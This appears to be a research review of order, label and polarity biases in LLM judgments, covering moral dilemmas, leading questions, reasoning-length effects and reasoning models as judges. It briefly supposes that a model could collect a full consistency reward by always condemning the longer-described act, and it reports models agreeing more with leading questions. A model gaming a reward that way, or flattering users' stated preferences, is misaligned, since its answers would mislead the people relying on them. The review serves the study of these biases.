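Training improved consistency on every test, with or without reasoning. On MT-Bench, the share of direct verdicts that changed with the order fell from 74.8% to 14.5%. Much of the improvement doesn't require the new method, though. Ordinary GRPO brought this model's consistency to 80.6% on MT-Bench and 85.1% on PreferenceBench. On MT-Bench, adding only the consistency reward raised it to 83.1%, adding only the comparison of scores across orders raised it to 84.2%, and adding both raised it to 88.0%. The extra benefit was often larger for Qwen3-8B, whose consistency on PreferenceBench was 77.3% with ordinary GRPO and 89.6% with the permutation-aware version. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the extra benefit was at most 1.8 points on any test.

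These gains carry over to new questions, but less fully to new layouts. In training, the letters stayed in their usual places while the options moved. On PreferenceBench, the trained Llama model's consistency fell from 87.2% in the usual layout to 62.8% when only the letters moved, and to 66.9% when each option moved with its letter. On JudgeBench, it rose from 58.3% to 79.0% when only the letters moved, but fell to 45.5% when each option moved with its letter. The model therefore hadn't learned to ignore layout in general. The study doesn't report how the original model performs in these altered layouts, so training may still have helped there.

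None of the seven tests involves a moral choice. Researchers could extend the method to moral questions by using people's verdicts as the correct answers, much as the chatbot comparisons rely on people's preferences. That would teach the model those people's moral views along with consistency. Without verdicts, only the consistency reward would remain, and a model could earn all of it by always condemning the act with the longer description.

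## Does a model give matching answers when a moral question is reversed?

Cheung, Maier and Lieder found polarity bias in chatbots, which often answered "no" to both a moral question and its reversed form. But simply reversing a question can't show why the answers conflict.

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang tried to find the cause by giving models 20 established dilemmas on subjects such as redistributing wealth and assisted dying. Each dilemma offers a choice between breaking a moral rule for a greater good and keeping the rule. Huang tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families in 23 configurations, which differ mainly in the amount of reasoning requested, and collected 1.35 million answers, each in a new conversation. Some models refused to answer the two veterinary dilemmas, so the main results cover at most 18 dilemmas.

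### Separating the verdict from the word and its position

A "yes" can reflect the model's view of the act, the word itself or the word's position, but also a tendency to affirm whatever the question proposes. Huang's method for separating these starts with the reversal. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the model endorses the rule-breaking course when asked whether it approves, which means answering "yes". Let *p*₂ be the probability that it endorses the same course when asked whether it opposes, which means answering "no". Then

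stance = *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1

bias = *p*₁ − *p*₂

and both run from −1 to 1. A model that favors the course has a high *p*₁ and a high *p*₂, so its view shows up in the sum. A pull toward "yes" raises *p*₁ and lowers *p*₂, so it shows up in the difference.

For example, a model might answer "yes" 30% of the time when asked whether it approves and 20% of the time when asked whether it opposes. Then *p*₁ = 0.3 and *p*₂ = 0.8. The stance is +0.1, which slightly favors the course, and the bias is −0.5, a strong tendency to answer "no". The bias also equals twice the overall share of "yes" answers minus one. Here that share is 25%, and 2 × 0.25 − 1 = −0.5.

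The next step is to print the permitted answers in both orders, "yes or no" and "no or yes". Huang's apparent bias is the bias with "yes" first, as in an ordinary test. The word pull is the average of the biases in the two orders, because changing the order doesn't affect it. The position pull is half the difference between the two biases. The two pulls add up to the apparent bias.

The word pull is still ambiguous, because "yes" always affirms the question. Huang therefore replaced the words with letters. In some prompts "A" meant yes and "B" meant no, and in others the meanings were swapped. The two letter assignments, two questions and two print orders make eight versions, in which yes is assigned to each letter and printed in each position equally often. A model that still tends to choose whichever letter means yes has what Huang calls verdict attachment, a preference for affirming the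 question whatever its content.

### Two opposite patterns

The results for two models without reasoning show how much a plain reversal can conceal.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent bias | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| Word pull | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Position pull | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Verdict attachment, with letters A and B | +0.04 | +0.42 |

An apparent bias of −0.91 means that Sonnet 4.5 said "yes" to only about 5% of the questions when the instruction printed "yes" first, whether the question was about approving or opposing. When the instruction printed "no" first, the effect of position reversed, giving a bias of about −0.48 and a "yes" share of about 26%. When letters replaced the words, the preference for the negative answer disappeared, although the model then favored the letter B. The bias came from the wording and position of the answer options. Claude Haiku 4.5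 showed the same pattern, with an apparent bias of −0.74.

The size of the Sonnet 4.5 figure is less certain than its direction. Only 43% of the planned sets of yes/no answers were complete, because the software couldn't read an answer in many of the model's replies.

GPT-5.6-Luna looks nearly unbiased in the yes/no format, but when it answered with letters, it affirmed about 71% of the questions. It therefore often approved of a course of action in one prompt and opposed the same action in another. The pattern held when Huang used numerals, plus and minus signs, Chinese words for yes and no, or the phrases "I do" and "I do not". It also held at all three reasoning settings, with estimates from +0.16 to +0.42.

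A balanced yes/no test, which asks the original and reversed questions with the answer options in both orders, cannot separate a model's tendency to affirm from its tendency to choose the word "yes". In every version "yes" affirms and "no" denies, so the test measures only the combined effect. If a model tends to affirm but avoids the word "yes", the two tendencies can cancel out.

Luna's word pull could be −0.03 in this way only if an aversion to "yes" of about −0.45 offset its pull toward affirming. Huang's other results don't show such an aversion. Luna favored "I do" in the versions where that phrase could stand for either answer, and it had almost no preference between Chinese words. Its bias may therefore arise mainly when it has to translate its answer into a code. That would still be a problem for anyone who uses coded answers, but the bias wouldn't be hidden in ordinary yes/no replies.

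The result also depends on how the question is reversed. "Approve" and "oppose" aren't exact opposites, since someone can do neither. Huang repeated the experiment on three models with fully rewritten questions, one asking about taking the rule-breaking course and the other about taking the alternative. With three sets of labels, Luna's verdict attachment fell from 0.38–0.42 to 0.07–0.13, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Its yes/no answers instead showed a word pull of −0.29. Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias went from −0.91 to −0.96, so its pattern doesn't depend on the pair of verbs.

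Huang concludes that neither release date nor scale explains which models have which biases. Sonnet 5, one of the newer models, had a verdict attachment of +0.26 without reasoning, while the older Sonnet 4.5 had almost none. GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, had almost no bias in the yes/no format without reasoning. But the developers don't publish the sizes of these models, and a moderate trend could easily go undetected in a sample of ten models from three companies. The finding shows little more than that newer or larger models aren't always free of these biases.

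Huang's finding that every configuration has some bias rests partly on very small effects. Of the 276 estimates, 139 had a 95% interval that excluded zero, compared with about 14 expected by chance. The intervals are not adjusted for the number of comparisons, and Huang's simulations suggest that they are somewhat too narrow. When multiple comparisons were corrected for and very small effects were excluded, 20 of the 23 configurations still showed a bias. The exceptions were the two Gemini models and GPT-5.5 at high effort, all of which reasoned before answering.

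### What reasoning changed

For seven models, Huang could compare answers without reasoning to answers at a higher reasoning setting. The table gives each component at both settings. The last column gives the typical length of the model's reasoning across all its answers.

| Model | Apparent bias | Word pull | Position pull | Verdict attachment | Median reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
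| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 → −0.42 | −0.40 → −0.28 | −0.33 → −0.14 | +0.04 → −0.06 | 639 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 → −0.22 | −0.70 → −0.15 | −0.21 → −0.07 | +0.04 → −0.09 | 476 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 → −0.18 | −0.15 → −0.16 | −0.13 → −0.02 | −0.01 → −0.01 | 656 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 → −0.04 | −0.23 → −0.06 | −0.09 → +0.02 | +0.05 → −0.02 | 191 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 → −0.04 | +0.03 → −0.04 | −0.02 → 0.00 | +0.10 → +0.03 | 161 |
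| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.01 → +0.11 | +0.01 → +0.10 | +0.01 → +0.01 | +0.22 → +0.12 | 229 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 → −0.09 | −0.03 → −0.02 | −0.05 → −0.08 | +0.42 → +0.22 | 65 |

Reasoning reduced the large biases in Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 5, and left every component close to zero in Opus 5. More than half of Haiku 4.5's apparent bias remained, even though the model always reasoned.

In Sonnet 4.6, the position pull nearly disappeared while the word pull remained. The software rejected many answers because the model had put "yes" or "no" in bold with a full stop inside the formatting. Counting those answers brings the word pull to −0.11, still clearly below zero. Huang also collected the maximum-reasoning answers about two weeks after the others, and hosted models can change under the same name. In a smaller set of matched questions, Sonnet 4.6's position effect without reasoning roughly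 halved between June and August, from −0.18 to −0.09. Part of the improvement may therefore be due to the later collection date rather than the extra reasoning.

GPT-5.4-mini shows that reasoning can introduce a bias. Its word pull was +0.01 without reasoning, +0.18 at low effort and +0.10 at high effort. The model did reason at both effort levels, and the increase from no reasoning to low effort is larger than chance would readily produce.

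Asking a model to reason doesn't guarantee that it will. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of calls, Sonnet 5 on 99.1% and Luna on 60.5%. When Huang gave Sonnet 4.6 a budget of 8,000 tokens, it typically used seven tokens. A comparison that labels such answers as reasoned would mostly compare direct answers with each other.

Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.22 while its apparent bias stayed flat. Huang interprets this to mean that Luna's biases were reorganized in a way the yes/no test does not detect. But even at high effort, Luna wrote no reasoning on 62% of the yes/no questions, compared with 21% of the questions answered by letter. The apparent bias may have stayed flat partly because Luna often did not reason on the yes/no questions, which are used to measure it.

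### Susceptibility and decisiveness

A test may show a small average bias only because it has few near-ties. To find out how much a question's form influences a model, Huang needed a measure of stance that doesn't rely on yes/no answers.

Each model rated how acceptable each course of action was, on scales from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The questions varied in wording, and some reversed the ends of the scale. Huang converted the ratings to a common range and subtracted the average for the rule-keeping course from the average for the rule-breaking one. The result, *θ*, runs from −1 to 1. Equivalent rating questions typically gave values of *θ* that differed by 0.10 to 0.21. The form of the question therefore affects ratings too, but these effects are much smaller than the largest yes/no biases.

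Huang then fitted a logistic curve to the answers. In the two versions of a question, the log-odds of endorsing the rule-breaking course are

(*θ* + *m*) / *w* and (*θ* − *m*) / *w*

Susceptibility, *m*, is how far the question's form shifts the answer, in the same units as the stance. The width *w*, which Huang writes as *s*, measures decisiveness. When *w* is small, even a slight leaning produces an almost certain answer. In the terms used earlier for the lying question, the leaning in log-odds is *θ*/*w* and the push from the form is *m*/*w*.

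The table shows why the two have to be separated. Both models have a push of *m*/*w* = 1, but the second has half the susceptibility and half the width. Each cell gives the probabilities that the model endorses the course of action in the two versions of the question.

| | Weak stance, *θ* = 0.1 | Clear stance, *θ* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| *m* = 0.2, *w* = 0.2 | 82% and 38% | 95% and 73% |
| *m* = 0.1, *w* = 0.1 | 88% and 50% | 99% and 95% |

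The second model appears more consistent, especially on the clearer question, because its own preference has more influence on its answers. The form of the question still shifts its log-odds by the same amount as the first model's.

Something similar happened when Haiku 4.5 reasoned. For the bias toward the word "no", *m* fell by 59%, from 0.42 to 0.17, but *w* fell just as steeply, from 0.38 to 0.14, so the push hardly changed (1.11 to 1.21). The answers became more consistent because the model's own stance influenced them more strongly. The push from position, however, weakened from 0.91 to 0.44. Reasoning can thus strengthen the leaning and weaken the push in the same model, depending on the bias. For Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 5, the fitted push from the word also became smaller, but the data are insufficient to estimate by how much.

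The fit also distinguishes between models whose average word bias is near zero. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so the question's form could easily have changed its answers, yet its *m* was only −0.03. The interval runs from −0.12 to +0.09, so the model may still be modestly susceptible. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three dilemmas. Its fitted push toward "no" was about as strong as Haiku 4.5's, though three dilemmas provide little evidence for that estimate. It might answer much less consistently on a test with more near-ties.

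Huang used Haiku 4.5's fitted values to predict its biases on ten new dilemmas, and fixed the predictions before reading the new yes/no answers. The average predictions were close to the observed averages: −0.44 predicted and −0.49 observed for word pull, and −0.37 predicted and −0.32 observed for position. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for the word and 0.39 for position. For position, reusing the average from the old dilemmas would have been more accurate.

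### Letting the model answer in its own words

Huang also removed the answer code and had the model say in its own words what it would do in the dilemma. A second model then judged whether the first had chosen one course of action, the other, or neither.

Models rarely avoided the choice. Across 21 configurations, two judge models from different families both found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 answers. The judges agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored, and they disagreed only about whether the model had made a decision. Huang checked 120 answers chosen to be difficult and also found this hard to determine, agreeing with one judge on 88% of them and with the other on 78%.

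The 99.3% figure shows that the answers were clear, but it doesn't show that the decisions were stable. The free-text decisions also correlated with the ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87 across configurations. This is better evidence for the method, because it means that two quite different ways of asking ranked the dilemmas similarly. Other features of the format may still have affected the free-text answers, since each story always introduced its facts in the same order. The models may also have seen these well-known dilemmas in training, so less familiar cases could produce less settled answers.

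### Saying no to acting and to stopping an act

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, reversed the situation instead of the verb. In one of their scenarios, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend who can end its suffering is waiting for instructions. The model is asked whether it will have the friend euthanize the deer. In the other version, the friend is about to euthanize the deer, and the model is asked whether it will stop the friend. A model that answers "no" to both does nothing each time, although the deer suffers in the first case and dies quickly in the second.

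Lee and colleagues count "no" to both versions of a question as omission bias and "yes" to both as action bias. They count a pair of answers as consistent if it leads to the same outcome in both versions. The table shows the results for 218 scenarios.

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
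| Llama 3.1, 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5, 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

In all three families with known sizes, the larger model was more consistent. This is better evidence than Huang's panel that scale helps on moral questions, because it compares models of the same family and generation. However, there are only three pairs, and Lee and colleagues decline to call the pattern a scaling law because the models may also differ in their training. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of omission bias but contradicted itself in 29% of scenarios, mostly by intervening both times, so omission bias alone is a poor measure.

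The rates are high partly because Lee and colleagues selected scenarios on which moral theories conflict. They had a language model answer 657 scenarios from five philosophical perspectives, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, and kept those on which at least two perspectives firmly preferred opposite outcomes. The average rate of omission bias was about 30% on these scenarios, compared with 17% on a random sample of all 657. Models contradicted themselves more on the selected scenarios, where one would also expect more near-ties.

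A tendency to answer "no" would look the same as a preference for inaction, because "no" means doing nothing in both versions, as it does in the question about reporting a colleague. Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, for example, might appear to have an extreme omission bias.

Lee and colleagues also tried four prompts that ask for more thought. Step-by-step reasoning and stating a moral principle before applying it both lowered the average rate of omission bias and raised the share of consistent answers. Some of the drop in bias, though, came from models that now answered "yes" to both versions. The average rate of omission bias rose when the model gave a tentative answer, argued against it and then answered again, and when it had to imagine the reversed situation first.

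Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that commits to an answer early may use its later reasoning to justify inaction. This explanation fits the prompt with a tentative answer, but it fits the prompt about the reversed situation less well, because that prompt doesn't require an early answer.

### Do newer models resist a leading question?

Huang contrasts the lack of a trend across releases with Parikh (2026), who found one. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh studied how models respond when a user hints at the desired answer. The current version covers 106 models and 20 personal decisions, from what to drink in the morning to which job to accept. Each model answered a neutral question, such as "Is coffee the better choice?", and a leading one, such as "Coffee is the better choice, right?". Parikh asked about both options in each decision, so a model's preference for coffee over tea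 cancels out.

In five of six model families, the oldest releases answered "yes" about as often or more often when the question ended in "right?" than when it didn't, and the newest answered "yes" less often. This leading wording raised the share of "yes" answers by 4 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and lowered it by 28 points for GPT-6.1-sol. The average correlation between release order and this change was −0.50.

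The trend depends on how the neutral question is worded. When the prompt named both options, the correlation was −0.32, but it weakened to −0.13 when models that almost never said "yes" to the neutral question were excluded. With "Should I go with coffee?" it was −0.11. Newer models are also usually more capable, so Parikh can't separate the effect of release date from that of capability.

A yes-no bias of the kind Huang measures accounts for part of the trend. When Parikh replaced "yes" and "no" with letters, much of the extra agreement in the more compliant models disappeared. The difference fell from 24 points to 6 for Phi-4 and from 16 to 0 for Qwen-2.5-72B. Resistance to the leading question was more robust, since 48 of the 49 models that clearly agreed less with it still did so with letters.

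The two studies are compatible because Huang's questions don't hint at what the user wants. Wording still affected the newer models in Parikh's study. Almost all the models, old and new, agreed more with "Coffee is the better choice, maybe?" than with the version ending in "right?", by 27 points on average. Compared with the neutral case, Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less when the question ended in "right?" and 14 points more when it ended in "maybe?".

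Parikh traced this last effect through the training of four openly documented models. The base models showed no clear difference in agreement between "maybe?" and "right?", but after further training all four agreed more with "maybe?", by 10 to 28 points. The results for one of them, OLMo 3.1 32B, also include a rare separate measurement of preference tuning. When the user said "I've settled on coffee" before asking, the base version agreed 19 points more than in the neutral case. This gap was still 19 points after supervised tuning but rose to 42 after preference tuning. The questions concerned everyday decisions, not moral dilemmas, but preference tuning made this model's answers depend more on how the user asked.

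## Does reasoning before the answer reduce order sensitivity?

In Huang's moral dilemmas, reasoning shrank the largest biases, but more than half of one remained, and one model developed a small new bias. Reasoning could produce mixed results like these if it weakens the influence of option order at one point and strengthens it at another.

### Where the order can act

Once a model has written "breaking the promise is worse", it only has to pick the letter that labels that act. If the written conclusion gives that letter log-odds of 8, a label bias of 0.5 for or against it changes its probability only to 99.98% or 99.94%. Reasoning should therefore remove most of the effect of label bias on the final step.

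The order can still influence what the model writes before that step. A trace (the text of a model's reasoning) that opens with three reasons why lying is serious makes the model less likely to judge promise-breaking to be worse.

Suppose the model weighs five considerations, and each adds 0.2 to the log-odds that it answers "lying is worse". If order adds 0.5 toward the first option only once, the log-odds are 1.5 when lying comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, so the verdict stays the same. If order adds 0.5 at every consideration, the log-odds are 3.5 and −1.5. The verdict then flips, as it did in the direct answers (0.7 and −0.3), but each answer looks far more certain.

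*The First Impression Problem* (Dang et al., 2026) provides some evidence that an early influence can act repeatedly, although it studied overthinking and not option order. It found that a reasoning model's first impression of the answer keeps affecting its reasoning, apparently because the model pays too much attention to the question. Removing the question during the reasoning reduced redundant text, and manually injecting a bias changed how much the model overthought. The influence persisted under every method the paper tried for curbing overthinking.

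### Longer traces, larger bias

Wang (2026), in *More Thinking, More Bias*, tested whether position bias grows with the length of the reasoning trace, using thirteen model configurations on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. In twelve of the thirteen, longer traces were associated with more position bias. The partial correlations, which measure the association left after a statistical adjustment, ranged from 0.11 to 0.41.

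These correlations don't show that writing more makes a model more biased, because models tend to write more about questions they find hard. Suppose half the questions on a test are near-ties, with a leaning of 0.2, and half are clear cases, with a leaning of 3. The push from the order is always 0.5, and reasoning changes none of these values. If the model writes 2,000 tokens about each near-tie and 200 about each clear case, only the questions with long traces flip. Length would then predict bias perfectly, even though shortening the traces would not make any answer less sensitive to order.

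*Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) gives an idea of how strong the link between length and difficulty can be. On tests of social stereotypes, reasoning traces were longer on average before wrong answers, with correlations between length and correctness of −0.15 to −0.23. These correlations are weak, but so are the lower values in Wang's range.

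Adjusting for accuracy would remove only part of the problem. Ok and colleagues found with matched questions that a model can answer correctly and still be close to undecided. A better adjustment would use how strongly the model favors one answer on each question, measured separately from the answers used to calculate the bias.

Bias could also lengthen the reasoning. If the model initially favors one option but its reasoning supports another, it may write more as it switches between them. An order that creates a misleading first impression would then lengthen the trace and sometimes bias the answer.

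*Value Leakage* (2026) reports a related effect in a study of how models' own values shape their numerical estimates. It sorted each model's answers into five equal groups by the length of the reasoning trace. In most models outside the Qwen family, answers with longer traces tended to be less biased, the opposite of Wang's result. For Claude Opus 4.7 at a very high reasoning setting, this held on eight of nine questions.

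But the models also reasoned longer and made more separate estimates when their first estimate fell on the "bad" side of a threshold in the question. Short traces therefore contained more answers that had started on the "good" side, so they would look more biased even if extra reasoning had no effect on bias. The researchers warn against treating their correlation as evidence that longer reasoning prevents bias. The same caution applies to a correlation between longer reasoning and more bias.

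### Setting the amount of reasoning

Researchers can hold question difficulty constant by giving the same model the same questions at several reasoning settings. This works only if the setting changes how much the model reasons, which it often failed to do in Huang's low-effort runs.

Kraishan, in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), tested this on cognitive biases, so it too did not measure option order. The study used seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen, including reasoning models paired with non-reasoning models from the same family. The reasoning models were limited to 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 thinking tokens, and Kraishan sampled each condition ten times, for 12,350 calls in all.

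GPT-5.1 used about 118 reasoning tokens at each of the four ceilings, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 exceeded theirs. Because GPT-5.1's amount of reasoning barely changed, a flat result across the ceilings would provide almost no evidence about the effect of reasoning.

Kraishan found no family in which the reasoning model was less biased than its ordinary counterpart, and no model whose bias reliably declined as it used more reasoning tokens. The second result relies on the trace lengths the models produced, so again the longer traces may belong to harder questions, which could hide any benefit from reasoning.

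### Cutting traces short

Wang also tried to test the causal claim by cutting traces short. For R1-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, this produced shifts of 16% to 32%. Such an experiment is more informative than a correlation because the researcher, rather than the question's difficulty, determines where the reasoning stops.

*Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) found that both accuracy and commitment to an answer rise as a model receives more of a reasoning trace. An answer could therefore change with a longer portion of the trace because the model has solved the problem, or because its preference for a position has grown stronger. Comparing different orders of the same question at each trace length would help to separate these explanations. As the traces get longer, the model's answers across orders should converge if it is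 making progress on the content, and diverge if the order is steering its reasoning.

Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, ran a test of this form but varied a person's sex or race instead of the order of options. Three open models with about 32 billion parameters read short profiles and predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000, would reoffend within two years or would default on a credit card. Each profile came in two versions that differed only in sex or race. The models answered once with thinking and once without, always taking the most probable token.

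The table counts pairs of profiles by whether the two versions received the same prediction.

| | Same prediction with thinking | Different predictions with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction without thinking | 37,208 | 3,508 |
| Different predictions without thinking | 620 | 68 |

Thinking raised the share of pairs with conflicting predictions from 1.7% to 8.6%. It created 3,508 conflicts and resolved 620, and it created more than it resolved in all nine combinations of model and task. Pan and colleagues saw the same pattern in two other models that they prompted to reason.

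The ratio of created to resolved conflicts depends heavily on how many conflicts there were without thinking, and there were only 688. Thinking removed 90% of them. In the pooled data, a pair that had disagreed without thinking was about as likely to disagree with thinking (9.9%) as a pair that had agreed (8.6%). Thinking apparently replaced most of the earlier disagreements with new ones.

The new conflicts were also much larger than the old ones. In pairs where thinking created a conflict, the average difference in the probability of "yes" between the two versions rose from 0.024 when the model answered directly to 0.835 after thinking. In pairs where thinking resolved a conflict, the difference fell from 0.143 to 0.022.

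To see how this happened, Pan and colleagues divided each trace into ten equal parts and made the model answer after each part. The difference between the two versions grew as the reasoning went on. Typically, the model kept its initial prediction on one version and drifted toward the opposite answer on the other. Reasoning thus made the model more certain of whichever answer a trace had reached, even if the other version's trace had reached the opposite one.

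It is less clear that sex or race caused the drift. Always choosing the most probable token removes random draws, but changing one word can still make a long reasoning trace diverge, even if the word is irrelevant to the conclusion. Thinking also widened the difference between groups in four of the nine combinations, narrowed it in four and left it about the same in one, never changing it by more than 3.5 percentage points, whereas a consistent prejudice would tend to widen it.

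A second edit irrelevant to the prediction, such as a punctuation change, would have shown how many conflicts arise from any small alteration. Studies of option order that compare long traces need the same control, because repeating the identical prompt at temperature zero may miss this instability. The analogy with order is also imperfect, because a model may treat sex or race as evidence about income, however objectionable that is, while the order of two options contains no evidence.

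### Why thinking models can look nearly immune

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* describes reasoning models as nearly immune to position bias on multiple-choice questions. It also found that their performance varied less than that of ordinary models with where the document containing the answer appeared among other documents. These results seem at first to contradict the finding that bias grows with the length of the reasoning trace.

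One finding comes from comparing answers with and without reasoning, and the other from comparing long and short reasoning traces. Suppose that when a model answers directly, the accuracy gap between positions is 5 points on easy questions and 30 on hard ones, and that reasoning cuts these gaps to 0 and 8. The longest traces would still show the most bias because they come from the hard questions.

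DeepSeek-R1's position bias in Wang's study was 0.019 overall but 0.071 in the quarter of cases with the longest reasoning traces. If the overall score is an average across four equal quarters, the other three must average about 0.002 ((4 × 0.019 − 0.071) / 3), and nearly all of the bias would come from the longest quarter.

Some of that concentration could be noise. Bias scores that cannot go below zero tend to be higher in small samples, because chance differences between positions count as bias. With a quarter as many questions, chance differences are about twice as large. Noise could therefore raise a score of 0.019 to roughly 0.04, but not to 0.071.

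A model would therefore look almost insensitive to order on an exam that rarely requires it to reason at length. Changes in individual answers can also cancel out in the accuracy gap, as they did in Hanna and Feng's test of step-by-step reasoning.

### Reasoning models as judges

A model's judgment of which of two responses is better often can't be checked the way a sum can. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning and ordinary models on this task. They used four collections of response pairs in which one response was labeled as preferred, and put that response first or last. The table shows how often two models from the same family chose it.

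| Collection | DeepSeek-V3, preferred response first | DeepSeek-V3, preferred response last | DeepSeek-R1, preferred response first | DeepSeek-R1, preferred response last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerton-DPO | 39% | 93% | 60% | 85% |
| Orca-DPO | 59% | 91% | 71% | 82% |
| Py-DPO | 61% | 93% | 76% | 79% |
| Truthy-DPO | 59% | 79% | 73% | 78% |

Wang, Lou and colleagues conclude that reasoning models favor the last option. DeepSeek-R1 favors it in all four collections, but DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from the same family, favors it much more strongly. The average difference between the two positions is 34.5 points for V3 and 11 for R1.

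The results for a second pair of models are less consistent. On Emerton-DPO, reasoning training reversed the direction of the bias. Llama 3.3 70B did 25 points better when the preferred response came first, while a version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 did 11 points better when that response came last. On Orca-DPO, both models did better with the preferred response first, and reasoning training slightly increased the gap, from 3 points to 5.

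Wang, Lou and colleagues suggest that reasoning models favor later options because their training texts usually put the conclusion after the reasoning. When they tested this by inserting "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two responses, the DeepSeek models chose the later response more often. DeepSeek-V3 showed a similar pattern, so they suspect that the DeepSeek models' shared training data contributes to it. If so, a model can prefer the last option without reasoning before it answers.

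We can't tell from the study how many individual judgments changed with the order, because some of the reported shares of unchanged judgments are inconsistent with the reported accuracies. On Py-DPO, V3's accuracy rose from 74% in the original arrangement to 93% with the preferred response last. At least 19% of its judgments must therefore have changed, but the reported share implies that only 7% did.

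Another test used factual questions with ten options. V3 answered 57% of the chemistry questions correctly when the right option came first and 37% when it came last. R1 scored 92% and 91%. But R1 was much more accurate overall, so it should have had far fewer near-ties between options.

Psychology allows a fairer comparison, because the two models started at similar accuracies, 81% and 83%. Moving the correct option to last place lowered V3's accuracy by 8 points and R1's by 1. This suggests that the reasoning model's advantage is not just higher accuracy, although this is a single comparison between models that differ in more than whether they reason. V3 also favored the first option here and the last option in the response pairs, so the direction of its bias depended on the task.

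### Choices with no correct option

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tested reasoning on choices that depend on taste and have no correct answer. In each prompt, the model chose between two investment portfolios described by their expected return and risk. One might offer an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and the other 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The choice depends on how much risk one will accept for a higher return.

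Buchanan and Foster, who ran the experiment, gave each portfolio a value

*V* = *μ* − *βR*

where *μ* is the expected return in percent, *R* is the average squared return, which rises with risk, and *β* measures the model's aversion to risk. The log-odds of choosing the first portfolio are then

*κ*(*V*₁ − *V*₂) + *α*

The first term is the leaning *s*, and *α* is the push *b* toward the first option. The scale *κ* measures decisiveness, meaning how strongly a given difference in value affects the choice. Because the first option was always labeled A, *α* combines position bias and label bias.

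They estimated these values for four small models, first with a direct choice and then with a prompt that asked for an explanation before the choice. The last column of the table, *α* divided by *κ*, shows how many percentage points of expected return being listed first is worth.

| Model | Push toward the first option, *α* | Decisiveness, *κ* | Value of being first, *α*/*κ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172 → 2.628 | 0.039 → 0.182 | 4.5 → 14.4 |
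| Ministral 3 8B | 0.384 → 1.520 | 0.098 → 0.237 | 3.9 → 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.717 → 2.134 | 0.249 → 0.260 | 2.9 → 8.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.305 → −1.141 | 0.311 → 0.608 | 1.0 → −1.9 |

The rise in *α* means that, between two portfolios of equal value, Llama would choose the first 54% of the time when answering directly and 93% of the time after an explanation. But if reasoning only sharpened the answers, as tuning can, *α* and *κ* would rise by the same factor and no more verdicts would depend on the order.

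Such a rise could be expected here because once an explanation ends by recommending a portfolio, the matching letter becomes almost certain. If a model recommends the first of two equal portfolios in 60% of its explanations, and each recommendation produces log-odds of 10 for its letter, the average log-odds for the first portfolio are 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Without an explanation, the same 60% preference would give log-odds of only 0.4. If the researchers read the log-odds after the explanation, the larger number could reflect the same preference for the first option.

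The ratio *α*/*κ* is a better guide because a uniform increase in decisiveness cancels out. It still grew in magnitude in all four models, roughly tripling in Llama and Gemma and nearly doubling in Qwen, where it also changed sign. Llama's *κ* rose almost fivefold, so greater decisiveness explains part of its fifteenfold rise in *α*, but it explains hardly any of Gemma's rise. By these estimates, an option's position could outweigh larger differences in value after an explanation than before it.

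Qwen's change of direction is less remarkable because its *α* also changed sign when the questions changed. Without any reasoning, *α* was 0.305 on the main set of portfolio pairs but averaged −0.987 over ten random samples of other pairs, a shift almost as large as the one from adding an explanation. Buchanan and Foster conclude that *α* is an average over a particular set of questions, not a constant of the model. The estimates for Llama, Ministral and Gemma were more stable across samples.

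They also counted how often seven models, answering directly, chose the same position when the two portfolios traded places. This happened in none of the 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, 14% of ordinary trade-offs, and 42% of pairs with equal value under the fitted formula. Without the same count for answers that follow an explanation, it is uncertain whether the larger *α*/*κ* means that models switch portfolios more often. The reasoning results also have no margins of error, and they come from four small models that reasoned because they were prompted to.

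Reasoning affected Llama 3.1 8B differently across three tasks. On pairs of chatbot responses, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues found that reasoning made the model's verdicts much more consistent between the two orders, even before they gave it their special training. On exam questions, Hanna and Feng found almost no change in its flip rate. On the portfolios, the estimated value of being listed first tripled with reasoning.

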